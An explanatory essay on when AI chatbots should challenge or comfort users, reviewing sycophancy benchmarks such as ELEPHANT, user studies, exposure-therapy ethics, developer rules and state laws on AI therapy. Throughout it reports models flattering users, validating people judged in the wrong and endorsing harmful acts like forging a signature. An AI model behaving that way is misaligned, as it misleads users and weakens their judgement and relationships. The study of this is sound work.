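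The researchers first tried the idea on themselves. One told a model about a personal difficulty and got a flippant reply, roughly that there were better things to do. The researcher put the phone down and got on with something else. GPT-4's standard reply offered sympathy and a list of suggestions, which prolonged the conversation without relieving any distress. Another researcher regularly uses "Debbie Downer", a prompt that makes the model harshly criticise every idea. This may be a good way to collect objections, but because the model criticises good and bad ideas alike, its criticism isn't evidence that an idea is bad.

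The team then held a two-hour workshop with 17 people, most of them men and most with some background in computing. Participants listed the traits of current AI systems, inverted them, and spent 45 minutes in teams designing fictional products. "Holmes.ai" would interrupt users who were about to spend too much on takeaways. "Tough Love" would give brutally honest feedback at work, perhaps using a brain sensor to choose the moment. The workshop collected ideas and worries but did not measure whether an antagonistic system changed anyone's behaviour.

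Cai and colleagues distinguish three kinds of antagonism: competing against the user, opposing the user's ideas, and attacking the user's conduct, appearance or character. Confrontation has a poor record in addiction treatment, and that evidence applies mainly to the third kind. Opposing someone's ideas is closer to ordinary criticism, where the content matters more than the rudeness.

Another of the workshop's products, the "Coming-Out Assistant", would let young LGBTQ+ people rehearse coming out to characters who react badly. The hostility is part of a situation the user has chosen to practise, as in exposure therapy, and the assistant itself can remain supportive. This seems the most promising use of an unpleasant chatbot, provided someone has considered what happens if the rehearsal goes badly.

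Cai and colleagues want users to opt in, understand the purpose and be ready, and they admit that people can still come to harm. A hostile manner can also work against the user's goal, as when one model they tested told a researcher that "quitting smoking is a stupid idea".

Franker AI feedback showed no clear advantage over flattery in Naveed and Fain's email experiment, and drinking is much harder to change than an email. The trials with human counsellors are a useful but imperfect guide for an AI coach that tackles habits. Being shamed by a machine may hurt less than being shamed by a person. But many patients walked out of confrontational treatment, and people can close an app more easily than they can leave a hospital.

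### What a demanding coach can use

A coach can be demanding without being harsh. The best-supported element is challenging people with specific facts about their behaviour. White and Miller cite research in which heavy drinkers cut down after receiving a letter, without any personal contact, that compared their drinking with other people's. A coach that tells the man he planned three beers and drank six gives him the same kind of information.

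Evidence also supports letting people choose the goal, though less directly. Motivational interviewing depends on this choice, but the trials tested the whole method, so we can't tell from them how much the choice contributes. Choosing the goal matters even more with a system like Holmes.ai, which has to classify a takeaway as a mistake. The system can remind a user of a budget she has set, but if she hasn't set one, it is imposing its designers' idea of a good life.

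Accountability, in which someone checks whether a person did what he said he would, could plausibly change behaviour, but its effect is harder to assess. White and Miller describe a small study in which half the patients improved on a ward that rewarded good behaviour, while none improved in intensive confrontational therapy. That fits the idea that people respond to consistent consequences, but a friendly check-in is different from a reward. Checking can also turn into shaming if a coach treats every missed target as a failure of character.

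Shame and threat have no comparable support. Programmes that relied on them mostly failed to change behaviour, and a few may have made it worse. But this doesn't justify hiding frightening facts. If the man's liver tests are bad, he needs to know, even though the news will probably scare him. A true, specific warning about his own liver gives him something to act on, unlike the exaggerated stories that the prisoners told the teenagers in New Jersey.

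## Do AI systems avoid upsetting people, and what follows when they do?

If a chatbot tells the man with bad liver tests that his liver is fine, his doctor can show that the chatbot is wrong. But people often ask chatbots questions that no test can answer, such as whether they treated a friend unfairly. To find out whether chatbots avoid upsetting people in these conversations, researchers needed a measure of sycophancy that doesn't depend on a right answer.

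### Measuring sycophancy without a right answer

*ELEPHANT* (Cheng, Yu and colleagues, 2026) starts from the sociologist Erving Goffman's idea of "face", the self-image a person wants to keep up in front of others. It defines social sycophancy as protecting a user's face too much, either by affirming the user or by not challenging them. In one example, a Reddit user asks whether it was wrong to pretend to be broke in front of a girlfriend of two years. OpenAI's GPT-4o replied that it wasn't, because the pretence seemed to come from "a genuine desire to understand" the relationship.

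ELEPHANT is a benchmark, a fixed set of prompts with rules for scoring the replies. Three of its scores cover validation (telling users that their feelings or views make sense), indirectness (hedging instead of giving clear advice) and accepted framing (going along with a doubtful assumption in the question). GPT-4o reads each reply and marks each behaviour as present (1) or absent (0). It marks human replies to the same prompts in the same way, and the model's score is

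score = average of (mark for the model's reply − mark for the human reply)

A score of zero means the model does this as often as people do. Three human annotators also labelled 450 examples, and GPT-4o matched their majority label at least 83% of the time.

The prompts include 3,027 open-ended requests for advice. Another 2,000 come from r/AmITheAsshole, a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and other users vote on whether the poster was in the wrong. Users judged the poster to be in the wrong in all 2,000 posts, and the human reply to each is the top-voted comment.

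On the open-ended requests, the 11 models validated the user in 72% of replies, compared with 22% for people. They were indirect in 84% (21% for people) and accepted the user's framing in 88% (60% for people). When the forum had judged the user to be in the wrong, the models protected the user's self-image 46 percentage points more often than the commenters did. One exception, Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash, validated these users about as often as people did and challenged their framing more often than people did.

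These gaps are large, but not all of them show a fault in the chatbots. Commenters on r/AmITheAsshole go there to pass judgement, so they set a blunt standard. Chatbots also tend to write longer replies, which gives them more chances to include a comforting sentence. A counsellor using motivational interviewing might score badly too, at least on indirectness. Cheng and colleagues accept that validation and indirectness are sometimes appropriate. Accepting the user's framing is closer to the real problem because it leaves any mistaken assumptions uncorrected, but people also did this most of the time.

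*When AI Gives Advice* (2025) describes two studies in which experts ranked language models' advice above top-voted Reddit advice, both overall and for effectiveness and warmth.

ELEPHANT's fourth score doesn't depend on the forum's standards. Cheng and colleagues took 1,591 conflicts in which the forum had sided with the person posting, and had GPT-4o rewrite each one from the other person's point of view. They then asked the model under test to judge, separately for each version, whether the narrator was in the wrong. A model that judges the conflict consistently shouldn't clear both narrators, even if its view is unpopular. On average, the models cleared both in 48% of cases, with rates ranging from 15% for Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Gemini to 68% for the small open model Llama-3-8B.

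This is the cleverest part of the benchmark, but a model could have good reasons for telling both narrators they were not at fault. The test doesn't let it answer that nobody was at fault, and the rewritten story may play down what the wrongdoer did. How a model works also seems to matter. Alexis Wang audited the test in *Measuring Moral Sycophancy Is Harder Than It Looks* and found that DeepSeek R1, which reasons at length before it answers, cleared both narrators less often.

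### Newer models

Klem and Peters (2026), in *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models*, ran ELEPHANT's tests on four newer models in April and May 2026. They used 1,000 posts by people whom the forum had judged to be in the wrong, and 1,000 pairs of opposing stories. They also compared using each model through the API with using it through an app or website. Researchers nearly always use the API, a direct connection for software developers. The public mostly uses an app or website, where the company can add its own instructions.

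| Share showing the behaviour (API / public website) | ChatGPT-5.3 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Gemini 3 Flash | DeepSeek-V4-Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Validation | 96% / 96% | 82% / 93% | 74% / 89% | 89% / 90% |
| Indirectness | 75% / 92% | 33% / 64% | 39% / 61% | 40% / 46% |
| Accepted framing | 63% / 93% | 45% / 60% | 63% / 59% | 62% / 63% |
| Clearing both narrators | 20% / 45% | 22% / 38% | 11% / 21% | 82% / 43% |

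Overall, three of the four models were more sycophantic on the public website, so most published scores may understate how much sycophancy ordinary users encounter. Company instructions to be warm and supportive are a plausible cause, but the study couldn't test this. On the last measure, DeepSeek was much less sycophantic on the website.

The levels in the first three rows are less reliable than the comparisons. Two people rated 100 of the replies. Where they agreed, they marked accepted framing in 30% of replies, while GPT-4o marked it in 52%. If GPT-4o overcounts equally for both versions of a model, the difference between them can still be real. The last row doesn't depend on a judge. The ChatGPT column quickly became outdated because OpenAI replaced GPT-5.3 as the default model during the study.

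### After a single conversation

AI systems' reluctance to upset people would matter less if users recognized it. Cheng, Lee and colleagues tested its effects on users in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (*Science*, March 2026).

They first measured how often 11 models endorsed something a user had done or planned to do. The models did so 49 percentage points more often than people. The headline result gives this as 49% more often, which understates the difference. On general advice questions, people endorsed the action 39% of the time and the models about 87%. The Decoder, a technology news site, reports that the gap ranged from 38 to 55 points across the models. The models also endorsed 51% of the actions that r/AmITheAsshole users had condemned, and 47% of a set of harmful actions, including lying and forging a signature.

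For the general questions, the percentages are based only on replies that clearly endorsed or rejected the action. A typical model did so in only 885 of 3,027 replies. When the models did give a verdict, they nearly always sided with the user.

Three preregistered experiments followed, with 2,405 participants in total. (Preregistered means the researchers committed to their analysis before seeing the data.) In the first two, people imagined themselves in one of four conflicts adapted from posts where the forum had judged the poster to be in the wrong. They then read a reply that either endorsed their actions or agreed with the forum. In the third, people recalled a real conflict of their own and discussed it for eight rounds with a chatbot set up to either endorse or disapprove of their actions.

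The table shows how much higher or lower people scored after the sycophantic version, in points on seven-point scales.

| Effect of sycophancy | Imagined conflict, tone varied (804 people) | Imagined conflict, source varied (801 people) | Own conflict, live chat (800 people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief that they were in the right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |
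| Rating of the reply's quality | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
| Trust in the adviser's integrity | +0.61 | +0.68 | +0.45 |
| Likelihood of returning for advice | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |

Repairing the relationship meant apologising, trying to improve the situation or changing one's own behaviour. Willingness to repair it fell by about 28%, 21% and 10% in relative terms. When participants wrote messages to the other person in the conflict, 75% apologised or admitted fault after the disapproving version, compared with 50% after the sycophantic one.

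People trusted a reply less when the researchers labelled it as AI, but the reply changed their judgement just as much. Changing the tone made no clear difference to their judgement either, so making a chatbot sound colder wouldn't fix the problem. This also suggests that a chatbot can disagree warmly without losing its effect. Participants often described the sycophantic chatbot as objective or fair, and those who thought their adviser was more objective were influenced more.

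The main weakness is that the experiments compare endorsement only with disapproval, so we can't tell whether flattery made people stubborn or disapproval made them contrite. Cheng and colleagues had a fair reason for leaving out a neutral version, because people often took neutral replies as endorsement.

It matters most for the live chats, because the experiment didn't establish who had been at fault in the participants' own conflicts. A chatbot that disapproves of everyone will persuade some people to apologise for things they were right to do. The imagined conflicts largely avoid this problem and had larger effects. Those results are good evidence that sycophancy can stop people from seeing that they were wrong, at least for a few minutes.

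### After three weeks

Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying*, followed people for longer and included a neutral chatbot. In the main study, they randomly assigned 1,364 American adults to a sycophantic chatbot, a neutral one, a challenging one or none. They asked people with a chatbot to have 12 conversations over three weeks, on topics chosen because flattery could do damage, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep. All three chatbots ran on GPT-4o. The neutral one presented several perspectives without taking sides, and the challenging one questioned users' views and offered counterarguments.

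Users of the sycophantic chatbot were less satisfied with their real-world social interactions than users of the neutral one (5.51 vs. 5.70 on a seven-point scale, d = 0.20), though both groups spent about as much time with other people. Users of the sycophantic chatbot still preferred friends and family to the chatbot for advice, but by 0.37 points less than the neutral group did (d = 0.19).

Ibrahim and colleagues think that effortless understanding from a chatbot leads people to hold their friends to a higher standard. Users of the sycophantic chatbot felt nearly as well understood by it as by the people in their lives, and this accounted statistically for about 41% of the difference in satisfaction. The explanation is plausible, but the effect is small and the satisfaction measure was exploratory. It is also unclear whether the sycophantic chatbot lowered satisfaction or the neutral one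 raised it, because people without a chatbot completed only the first and last surveys, not the weekly ones.

The same team ran a further experiment with 1,099 people. After a single conversation about a conflict, people who had used a sycophantic chatbot did not blame the other person more than people who had used a neutral one, and were no worse at taking the other person's perspective. The *Science* experiments measured different outcomes, namely whether people felt they were in the right and were willing to apologise, so the findings don't contradict each other. But the new result gives some reason to suspect that disapproval caused part of the effect in the *Science* experiments.

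Users of the challenging chatbot felt less understood than users of the sycophantic one, found the conversations less helpful and were less inclined to act on the advice. They were not significantly more likely to drop out, unlike many patients in confrontational addiction treatment, but the researchers paid them a bonus for finishing. The sycophantic chatbot's effect on emotional well-being did not differ from that of the neutral or the challenging one. In this trial, being challenged 12 times over three weeks made people feel neither better nor worse.

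In a separate study, 500 people briefly tried all three chatbots without knowing which was which, and just over half (54.6%) most wanted to keep using the sycophantic one. Those who chose it tended to say that it understood them best and was easy to talk to, but they were no more likely than others to say that it gave the most useful advice.

### Following advice without feeling better

Researchers at the UK AI Security Institute studied what happens after people take a chatbot's advice. In *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025), 2,302 people in Britain talked to GPT-4o for 20 minutes. Most discussed a problem with their health, career or relationships, while a randomly chosen comparison group discussed hobbies.

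Two to three weeks later, about 75% of those who had discussed a problem said they had followed the advice, compared with 60% of the hobby group. More than 60% did so even when the advice was consequential or hard to reverse. The problem group's well-being was slightly lower than the hobby group's right after the conversation, but no different at the follow-up. In both groups, 6 to 8% of people had clinically meaningful increases in anxiety or depression.

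So talking about a problem made people slightly less comfortable and brought no measurable gain over talking about a topic such as gardening. The advice may still have been useful, since a single conversation may be too little to change someone's general well-being, and a mood questionnaire might not capture the benefit of good advice about a sore knee. The study also didn't vary how much the chatbot challenged people, so it can't show whether franker advice would have helped more.

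It includes an exploratory analysis in which people were more likely to follow advice from conversations with more flattery, although sycophancy as a whole had no clear link to whether they followed it. They were also more likely to follow advice that surprised them, which suggests that they don't act only on what they wanted to hear. Both findings are correlations. People may also be more discerning than the 75% figure implies, since *Tailored to you* (2026) describes an experiment in which few people adopted moral advice that an AI had justified badly.

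### The case for validation

Some users don't regard any of this as a problem. Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana (2026), in *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI*, collected 3,600 posts and about 140,000 comments from the second half of 2025 on a Reddit forum about ChatGPT. They estimate that about 10% of the discussion was positive about sycophancy or related behaviour and about 9.5% was negative. They got these figures by counting emotional words, a crude method, so the near tie means little and the comments themselves are more informative.

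One commenter, who claimed to work in mental health, praised GPT-4o for telling people in distress that seeking support took courage. Others said validation had helped them recognise abuse or get through a crisis, and some believed it had saved their lives. A kind reply late at night may well help a person who lives alone and expects contempt from everyone.

Other users described harm. Someone with health anxiety complained that ChatGPT kept the worry going by supplying illness statistics on request, much as reassurance can in OCD. Another believed in a project because ChatGPT praised it, then gave it up after learning that the praise was worthless. About 8% of the discussion concerned instructions for making ChatGPT less agreeable. Noshin and colleagues conclude that developers should adapt validation to the context instead of removing it.

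One user defended ChatGPT by citing Carl Rogers, the psychotherapist who argued that therapists should offer clients "unconditional positive regard". This is a serious argument for chatbots to be warm, but a weaker one for them to agree with users. The counsellor who asked the drinker about his Saturdays accepted him but not his account of his drinking. A chatbot can likewise tell someone that asking for help took courage and still say that their plan is a bad one.

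In *The Social Sycophancy Scale*, Rehani, Oldemburgo de Mello and colleagues (2026) found that people who rated a chatbot as more sycophantic also tended to rate it as more empathetic. Across three studies, 877 people read conversations between a user and a chatbot and rated the chatbot. The researchers settled on eight questions to measure sycophancy, covering uncritical agreement, obsequiousness (such as excessive flattery) and excitement. In the two studies that used these questions, the correlations between sycophancy and empathy ratings were 0.32 and 0.24.

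The three parts of the scale behaved very differently, however.

| Correlation with | Perceived empathy | Trust |
|---|---|---|
| Uncritical agreement | 0.34 and 0.34 | −0.01 and 0.02 |
| Obsequiousness | 0.09 and −0.06 | −0.26 and −0.34 |
| Excitement | 0.45 and 0.45 | 0.24 and 0.25 |

On these figures, a developer could probably remove the flattery without making a chatbot seem less caring, and users might trust it more. Excitement needn't be a problem, since an editor can be enthusiastic about a novel and still say that the plot fails. Agreement is the difficulty, because people tend to see a chatbot that agrees as one that understands. But the participants were judging a chatbot's conversations with another person, and flattery may be easier to resent when it is aimed at someone else. In the *Science* experiments, the flattery concerned the participants' own actions, and they trusted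 the flatterer more.

### Better intentions and better lives

There is fairly strong evidence that sycophancy changes what people think and intend, but much less that it changes what they do. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (Maier, Wong and colleagues, 2026), participants made a donation decision with real incentives after talking to a chatbot, talking to another person or getting no advice. They rated the chatbots as more trustworthy, convincing and sycophantic than the human advisers, but their donations did not differ between the three conditions. The effects could have cancelled out if different advisers pushed in different directions.

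The same gap makes it hard to know whether a more challenging chatbot would help people. Someone who tells a researcher she is willing to apologise may never do it, just as better attitudes after a prison visit didn't keep the Californian teenagers out of trouble. She might also apologise and make things worse, or find that she should have ended the friendship. The *Science* experiments ended before any of this could happen. The three-week study ran longer, but its challenging chatbot questioned everyone's views, whether or not they were wrong. A chatbot that challenged only people who were mistaken might have done better.

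All these studies also measured outcomes for the user, although an honest answer about a conflict may mostly benefit someone else. A man who learns that he treated his girlfriend badly could feel worse about himself but treat her much better. To find out, researchers would have to follow the couple for months and ask each of them whether anything had changed.

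## When is it right to upset someone who came for help?

A chatbot might help the couple a lot by telling that man the truth. But he may only have wanted to vent, and evidence that frankness helps people on average can't settle whether upsetting him is right. Exposure therapists have had to think hard about this question because they frighten people on purpose and some of their colleagues consider it cruel.

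### What clinical ethics requires

The American Psychological Association's ethics code requires psychologists to take reasonable steps to avoid harming their clients. Lilienfeld (2007) complains that the profession was nevertheless slow to take harmful treatments seriously. One leading psychotherapy handbook devoted about two and a half of its 821 pages to adverse effects. The duty is to avoid harm, so a therapist doesn't breach it merely by frightening a client for an hour. But she needs good reason to think that the fear will pass and that the client will benefit from the experience.

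Olatunji, Deacon and Abramowitz (2009), in *The Cruelest Cure*, argue that exposure becomes ethically problematic largely when the therapist can't provide a safe and professional setting. Wolitzky-Taylor, Viar-Paxton and Olatunji (2012), in *Ethical Issues When Considering Exposure*, describe what such a setting involves.

The therapist has to keep getting consent throughout treatment. The man with the dog phobia agreed to exposure therapy, but that doesn't allow his therapist to surprise him with a Great Dane the following week. She should describe each new exercise beforehand and go ahead only if he accepts it. He can renegotiate or back out at any point, including halfway through. If he hesitates, she may remind him why they are doing this or ask what he could learn by going ahead that he wouldn't learn otherwise, but she may not coerce him.

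He also has to understand the reason for the exercise. Wolitzky-Taylor and colleagues suggest that a therapist who explains it badly isn't necessarily taking an ethical risk, though she may struggle to get patients to face what they fear. That seems too lenient, because someone who agrees to be frightened without knowing the purpose hasn't given very informed consent.

The distress should be no greater than the treatment needs, which is one reason to start with the spaniel. To judge physical risk, Wolitzky-Taylor and colleagues suggest asking whether other people ordinarily face the situation without coming to harm. Joggers meet loose dogs all the time, so visiting an off-lead park passes the test. A woman who was assaulted in an alley at night shouldn't go back to the same dangerous street, but she might visit an alley in a safe neighbourhood. The test has exceptions in both directions.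 Someone with severe asthma shouldn't practise breathing through a straw, even if it is harmless for others, while a patient with a severe fear of vomiting may eventually need to make herself vomit.

Competence matters because a therapist who eases off or apologises out of kindness can weaken the treatment. Wolitzky-Taylor and colleagues therefore want supervisors to watch trainees' sessions. A therapist also has to handle exercises that go wrong. For example, if a dog knocks a patient over, the therapist can help her notice that she was unhurt and got up again.

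Finally, someone has to keep track of how the person is doing afterwards. Most of the experts surveyed by Taher and colleagues wanted this too. A therapist will normally see the man next week, but a chatbot may never hear from him again, and his silence could mean that he is better or that he gave up.

There is some evidence that patients accept exposure on these terms. Wolitzky-Taylor and colleagues cite a study in which people with panic disorder rated exposure as very useful, even though they didn't much like it. They also cite a search for court cases over exposure therapy that found none. This offers limited reassurance, because few therapists use exposure and few unhappy patients sue.

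It would be absurd to apply these conditions to every uncomfortable remark. An editor doesn't need written consent to tell a novelist that chapter three drags. A helper needs to meet more of the conditions the more distress she plans to cause and the less the person could have expected it. Someone who asks a chatbot what is wrong with her essay has already agreed to hear the answer, but asking for help wording a birthday message to her sister isn't consent to an analysis of their relationship.

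### A threshold for pressing someone

Consent permits a helper to upset someone but doesn't make it a good idea. The rule below illustrates how the helper might weigh the decision, and all its numbers are invented.

Suppose the counsellor is deciding whether to press the drinker about his Saturdays. With probability p, pressing works and he gains a benefit B. Otherwise it does him harm H. He feels distress D in either case. On average, pressing leaves him better off if

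p × B − (1 − p) × H − D > 0

which is the same as

p > (H + D) / (B + H)

| Benefit (B) | Harm (H) | Distress (D) | Press only if p is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4 | 1 | 0.36 |
| 10 | 20 | 1 | 0.70 |
| 10 | 4 | 3 | 0.50 |
| 10 | 0 | 1 | 0.10 |

In the first row, the counsellor could reasonably press him even if she thought it would probably fail. In the second, failure is much worse, perhaps because he has been suicidal, so she would need to be fairly confident that pressing him would work. The last row describes a challenge that does no harm if it fails, like a comment on an essay that the student can ignore. If the distress is greater than the possible benefit, the threshold rises above 1 and no amount of confidence is enough. This may be true of the healthy person who has a terrible time on a mindfulness course.

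The formula compares pressing with doing nothing, which is rarely the only alternative. A gentler option that also helps raises the threshold for pressing, which is why it makes sense to cause the least distress that works. Suppose a gentler question would do the drinker 3 points of good on average. Pressing then has to do more than 3 points of good on average, rather than more than 0, so the threshold in the first row rises from 0.36 to 0.57.

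The formula has no term for consent, however. A therapist who was 90% sure of success could use it to justify hiding a dog in the waiting room. Counting the patient's lost trust as part of the harm would rule out most ambushes, but many people would say that he has a right to decide what happens to him even if the ambush would cure him and he would never find out it was planned. That seems right, so the formula should only help to choose among the things he has agreed to.

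The formula also doesn't show that the helper estimates p, while the person she presses bears the harm if she is wrong. A company has another reason to misjudge, because a user who feels insulted may cancel a subscription, while one who is wrongly comforted probably won't notice. And B leaves out anyone else who benefits, such as a girlfriend who gets an apology.

A widely used model can repeat one error in every similar conversation until somebody measures the results. Suppose a chatbot uses the values in the first row, estimates p at 0.5, and presses a million people. If the estimate is right, they gain an average of 2 points each, although half a million of them are harmed. If p is actually 0.3, they lose an average of 0.8 points each. A therapist who made the same error would make it with a few dozen patients and might notice their dismay, and other therapists would make different errors.

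This is a good reason to test a chatbot that challenges people before releasing it widely, but it doesn't justify comforting everyone in the meantime, because a model that wrongly reassures people repeats that error just as often.

### Hard cases

A novelist asks a chatbot only which publishers to approach, but it judges that her plot fails. She may have already heard this from friends and decided to submit the book anyway, or the chatbot may be wrong. But if nobody has told her, she may collect 30 rejections without learning why, and people tend to underestimate how much others want this kind of feedback. The chatbot could give her the list, mention that it sees a problem with the plot, and offer to explain. The offer is itself bad news, but it lets her decide how much to hear. When silence could be dangerous, as when someone mentions two medicines that shouldn't be taken together, the chatbot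 should give the warning without asking first.

A person can also give conflicting instructions. On Monday, the woman who is afraid of her landlord tells a chatbot to make her call him the next day, whatever she says. On Tuesday, she tells it to leave her alone. She expected to resist, so a coach who gives up at her first protest is no use to her. Giving up may also teach her that the call was too much. But on Tuesday she knows how bad it feels, which she didn't know on Monday, and the chatbot can't tell ordinary nerves from a panic attack.

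The clinical rule favours what the woman said on Tuesday, because a patient can revoke consent at any time, though the therapist may restate the reasons first. So the chatbot could remind her once of what she asked for, offer something easier, such as writing down what she will say, and then stop if she still says no. Some people do want a stronger commitment, and they buy apps that lock them out of social media for the evening. But those apps only withhold something, and Monday's permission doesn't seem enough to justify a chatbot actively pressing a frightened person after she has told it to stop.

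For children, Wolitzky-Taylor and colleagues require both ongoing consent from parents and the child's own agreement, after an explanation suited to the child's age. A chatbot would struggle to meet these conditions because it may not know that a user is 14 or have any contact with the parents. Requiring a parent's permission would also shut out teenagers who need help with problems their parents cause.

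It can be right for a chatbot to upset a minor, because anxious children are among the people exposure helps most, and pupils need to hear what is wrong with their essays. But the Scared Straight trials showed that adults can seriously harm young people by frightening them for their own good. It might be sensible to let a chatbot criticise a teenager's homework as frankly as a good teacher would, while leaving planned exposures to programmes with a responsible adult involved. That adult needn't always be in the room, since Wolitzky-Taylor and colleagues say children can safely do exposures without their parents there, and that this is usually better for them.

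In its principles for users under 18, OpenAI puts safety ahead of other goals but also tells its models not to condescend to teenagers. These aims will sometimes conflict, since protecting a 16-year-old from an honest opinion is condescending.

The hardest case is the woman who is certain that her skin is repulsive. Jonathan and colleagues note that patients without insight may think exposure has nothing to do with their problem, and may need a longer discussion of why it could help. The argument for pressing her is that her illness is causing the refusal, so if her therapist simply defers to her, the illness determines whether she is treated. The argument against is that she can't give informed consent to a test of her belief if she doesn't regard it as a belief. Her exposure hierarchy would also be harder to make safe, whether GPT-5 or a specialist wrote it.

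A therapist may get further by starting from something they both accept. The woman might agree that she has lost two jobs by staying at home and wants to keep the next one, and she can consent to exercises that serve that goal. This takes patience and may fail. But the confrontational counsellors who treated every denial as proof that the client was in denial show how badly a helper can go wrong once she stops counting disagreement as evidence that she may be mistaken. A chatbot is in an even worse position because it has only the user's description, and some people who insist that nothing is wrong with them are correct.

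### Letting users pick a coach

Many of these difficulties would shrink if people told a chatbot in advance how much they wanted it to challenge them. In August 2026, Anderson and colleagues proposed that developers offer at least one widely available mode that aims for users' long-term well-being instead of their immediate approval. Users would opt in and choose a role for the model. A concierge carries out requests, a collaborator thinks a problem through with the user, and a coach challenges them.

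Suppose the drinker picks the coach and tells it that he wants to be up in time for his daughter's football matches. When he later asks for a good bar near work on a Friday, the coach might point out that he has missed three of her last four matches. Its objection has to be brief and tied to evidence or a goal he has stated. He can overrule it, change the goal or switch to the concierge. Anderson and colleagues also want the coach to escalate gradually, from a nudge to a challenge and, when the stakes are high, to suggesting that he get help elsewhere. If he keeps coming back for reassurance or starts losing sleep, the coach should point out the pattern and ask whether he wants it to take a different role.

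Anderson and colleagues respond to several objections. Some people think today's approach is the best default, and Anderson and colleagues would leave that default alone. Others worry about privacy, and the reply is that any follow-up on how users fare should be voluntary and collect as little as possible. Still others think developers could get the same result by redesigning the app without retraining the model. Anderson and colleagues doubt that this would last, because a model trained for approval would keep working against the redesign.

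The remaining objection is paternalism, meaning interference with people's choices for their own good. The paper answers that users choose the mode, see the reasons for any pushback and can reverse it. It concedes that labels and default settings can still steer people, and calls for someone to audit them. This answer is good but incomplete, and the paper undermines it by comparing a trustworthy adviser to a parent who won't give in to every request for sweets. Parents may overrule small children because the children can't yet judge for themselves, and a chatbot's adult users would resent that assumption about them.

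The people who most need a challenge may never choose the coach, which is a more serious problem that Anderson and colleagues don't discuss. The woman who asks about the door handle wants certainty, so she has good reason to stay with the concierge. People often don't know they are being flattered. In the *Science* experiments, participants described the sycophantic chatbot as objective, and someone who thinks he is already getting a frank opinion won't look for a setting that provides one. The proposed check for repeated reassurance seeking wouldn't apply to either of them, because it is part of the mode they haven't turned on.

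The objection is strong, but it isn't enough to reject the proposal. In a study by Ibrahim and colleagues, nearly half the people who compared chatbots preferred one that didn't flatter them. People also choose demanding teachers and personal trainers, often because they know their own weaknesses. A mode that helps only people like these is still worth having. Developers could get more people to use it by asking every new user to pick a role, or by having the ordinary model suggest the coach when someone has asked the same question five times.

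Making everyone use the coach would solve the selection problem but bring back the consent problem. It may be better to separate honesty from pressure. Nobody should have to opt in to a truthful answer, so the concierge shouldn't tell the woman's husband that his business plan is brilliant when it isn't. Reminding him every morning that he promised to find a bookkeeper is pressure, so it should do that only if he asks.

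### What the developers' rules say

The largest developers already draw roughly this line in writing. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which sets out how the company wants its models to behave, says that a model should be a "firm sounding board" and not "a sponge that doles out praise". The facts in an answer shouldn't change because the user has expressed an opinion, whether positive or negative. If a user calls an adequate definition "kind of bad", a model breaks the rule by agreeing.

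OpenAI also rules out white lies. In one example, a user who has cheated on his girlfriend asks whether she will ever forgive him. The model must not say it is sure she will. It should say it can't predict this and offer to talk about how people rebuild trust. By default, models also shouldn't deliberately withhold information that would materially change what the user believes. Read strictly, this could require a chatbot to tell the novelist about her plot.

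The examples are milder than the rules. In the sample answer about a haiku with the wrong number of syllables, the error comes up only after some lengthy praise, along with an assurance that ignoring the pattern is perfectly fine. That may be true for a poem about a McFlurry, but a developer who trained a model on many examples like this one could end up with one too soft to be a firm sounding board.

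OpenAI also limits how far a model should push. When a user asks whether to break up with her boyfriend, the model should help her think about what has changed, but telling her to leave him breaks the rules. This distinction between challenging people and deciding for them is sound, though if applied too cautiously it could keep a model from ever taking a position.

Some of these rules are firmer than others. OpenAI lets developers and users override the rules against lying and sycophancy with explicit instructions, so a company could build a constantly flattering companion app on an OpenAI model. But nobody can override the rule that a model must not undermine a user's capacity or desire for relationships with other people. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* list two later revisions. The first, in December 2025, added the principles for teenagers. The second, in August 2026, clarified what a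 model should do when a question rests on a false or unsupported premise, the situation that ELEPHANT's measure of accepted framing covers.

Anthropic's equivalent is a constitution for its Claude models, which Anthropic treats as the final authority on how they should behave. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) tells Claude not to flatter people or serve their short-term impulses at the expense of their long-term interests, and it counts white lies as lies. Claude may choose what to emphasise and put things compassionately, and users can ask for blunt or harsh feedback.

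The constitution's standard for acceptable reliance on Claude is whether the person would endorse it on reflection. This is a reasonable standard for long-term interests generally, and it explains why the woman with OCD might later be grateful that she didn't get an answer. But she hasn't reflected yet, so the model has to guess what she would conclude, and a meddling adviser could defend almost anything that way. The constitution also warns Claude against moralising when nobody asked, which should restrain some of the guessing.

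Writing a rule doesn't make a model follow it. OpenAI calls the Model Spec a "north star" and has published tests that measure how well its models follow it. The tests cover the Spec's full range of goals, so a good overall score wouldn't show that a model rarely flatters people.

### The law on AI therapy

American lawmakers have focused more on who may provide therapy than on what a chatbot may say. In August 2025, Illinois prohibited anyone from offering therapy to the public, including through AI, unless a licensed professional conducts it. Professionals may use AI for administrative work and some other support, but they may not let it talk to clients therapeutically, make therapeutic decisions, detect emotions or mental states, or produce treatment plans without their review. Violators face fines of up to $10,000.

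On these terms, an Illinois therapist could ask GPT-5 to draft an exposure hierarchy and then correct the draft herself. She apparently couldn't use a system that judges a patient's fear from his pulse, even if it were more accurate than she is. A chatbot that led patients through exposure by itself would be illegal.

Also in 2025, Nevada barred companies from claiming that their AI can provide mental health care. Utah was more permissive. That year it allowed mental health chatbots but required them to disclose that they are not human, and restricted what their makers could do with users' data.

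The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates software as a medical device when the maker intends it to diagnose or treat a disorder. In 2024, the FDA cleared Rejoyn, a scripted app for depression. By November 2025, when its advisers met to discuss mental health devices that use generative AI, it had not authorised any.

Both the Illinois law and the FDA's approach depend heavily on what a product claims to do, which is understandable because a company that promises treatment invites people to rely on it. An app that offered to treat the woman with OCD, and asked her to put up with her doubt for an evening, would need a licensed professional in Illinois and probably the FDA's permission. Oddly, a general-purpose chatbot that answers her question about the door handle 40 times a night may need neither, because it doesn't claim to be therapy.

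## How can a model be trained to challenge people only when it helps?

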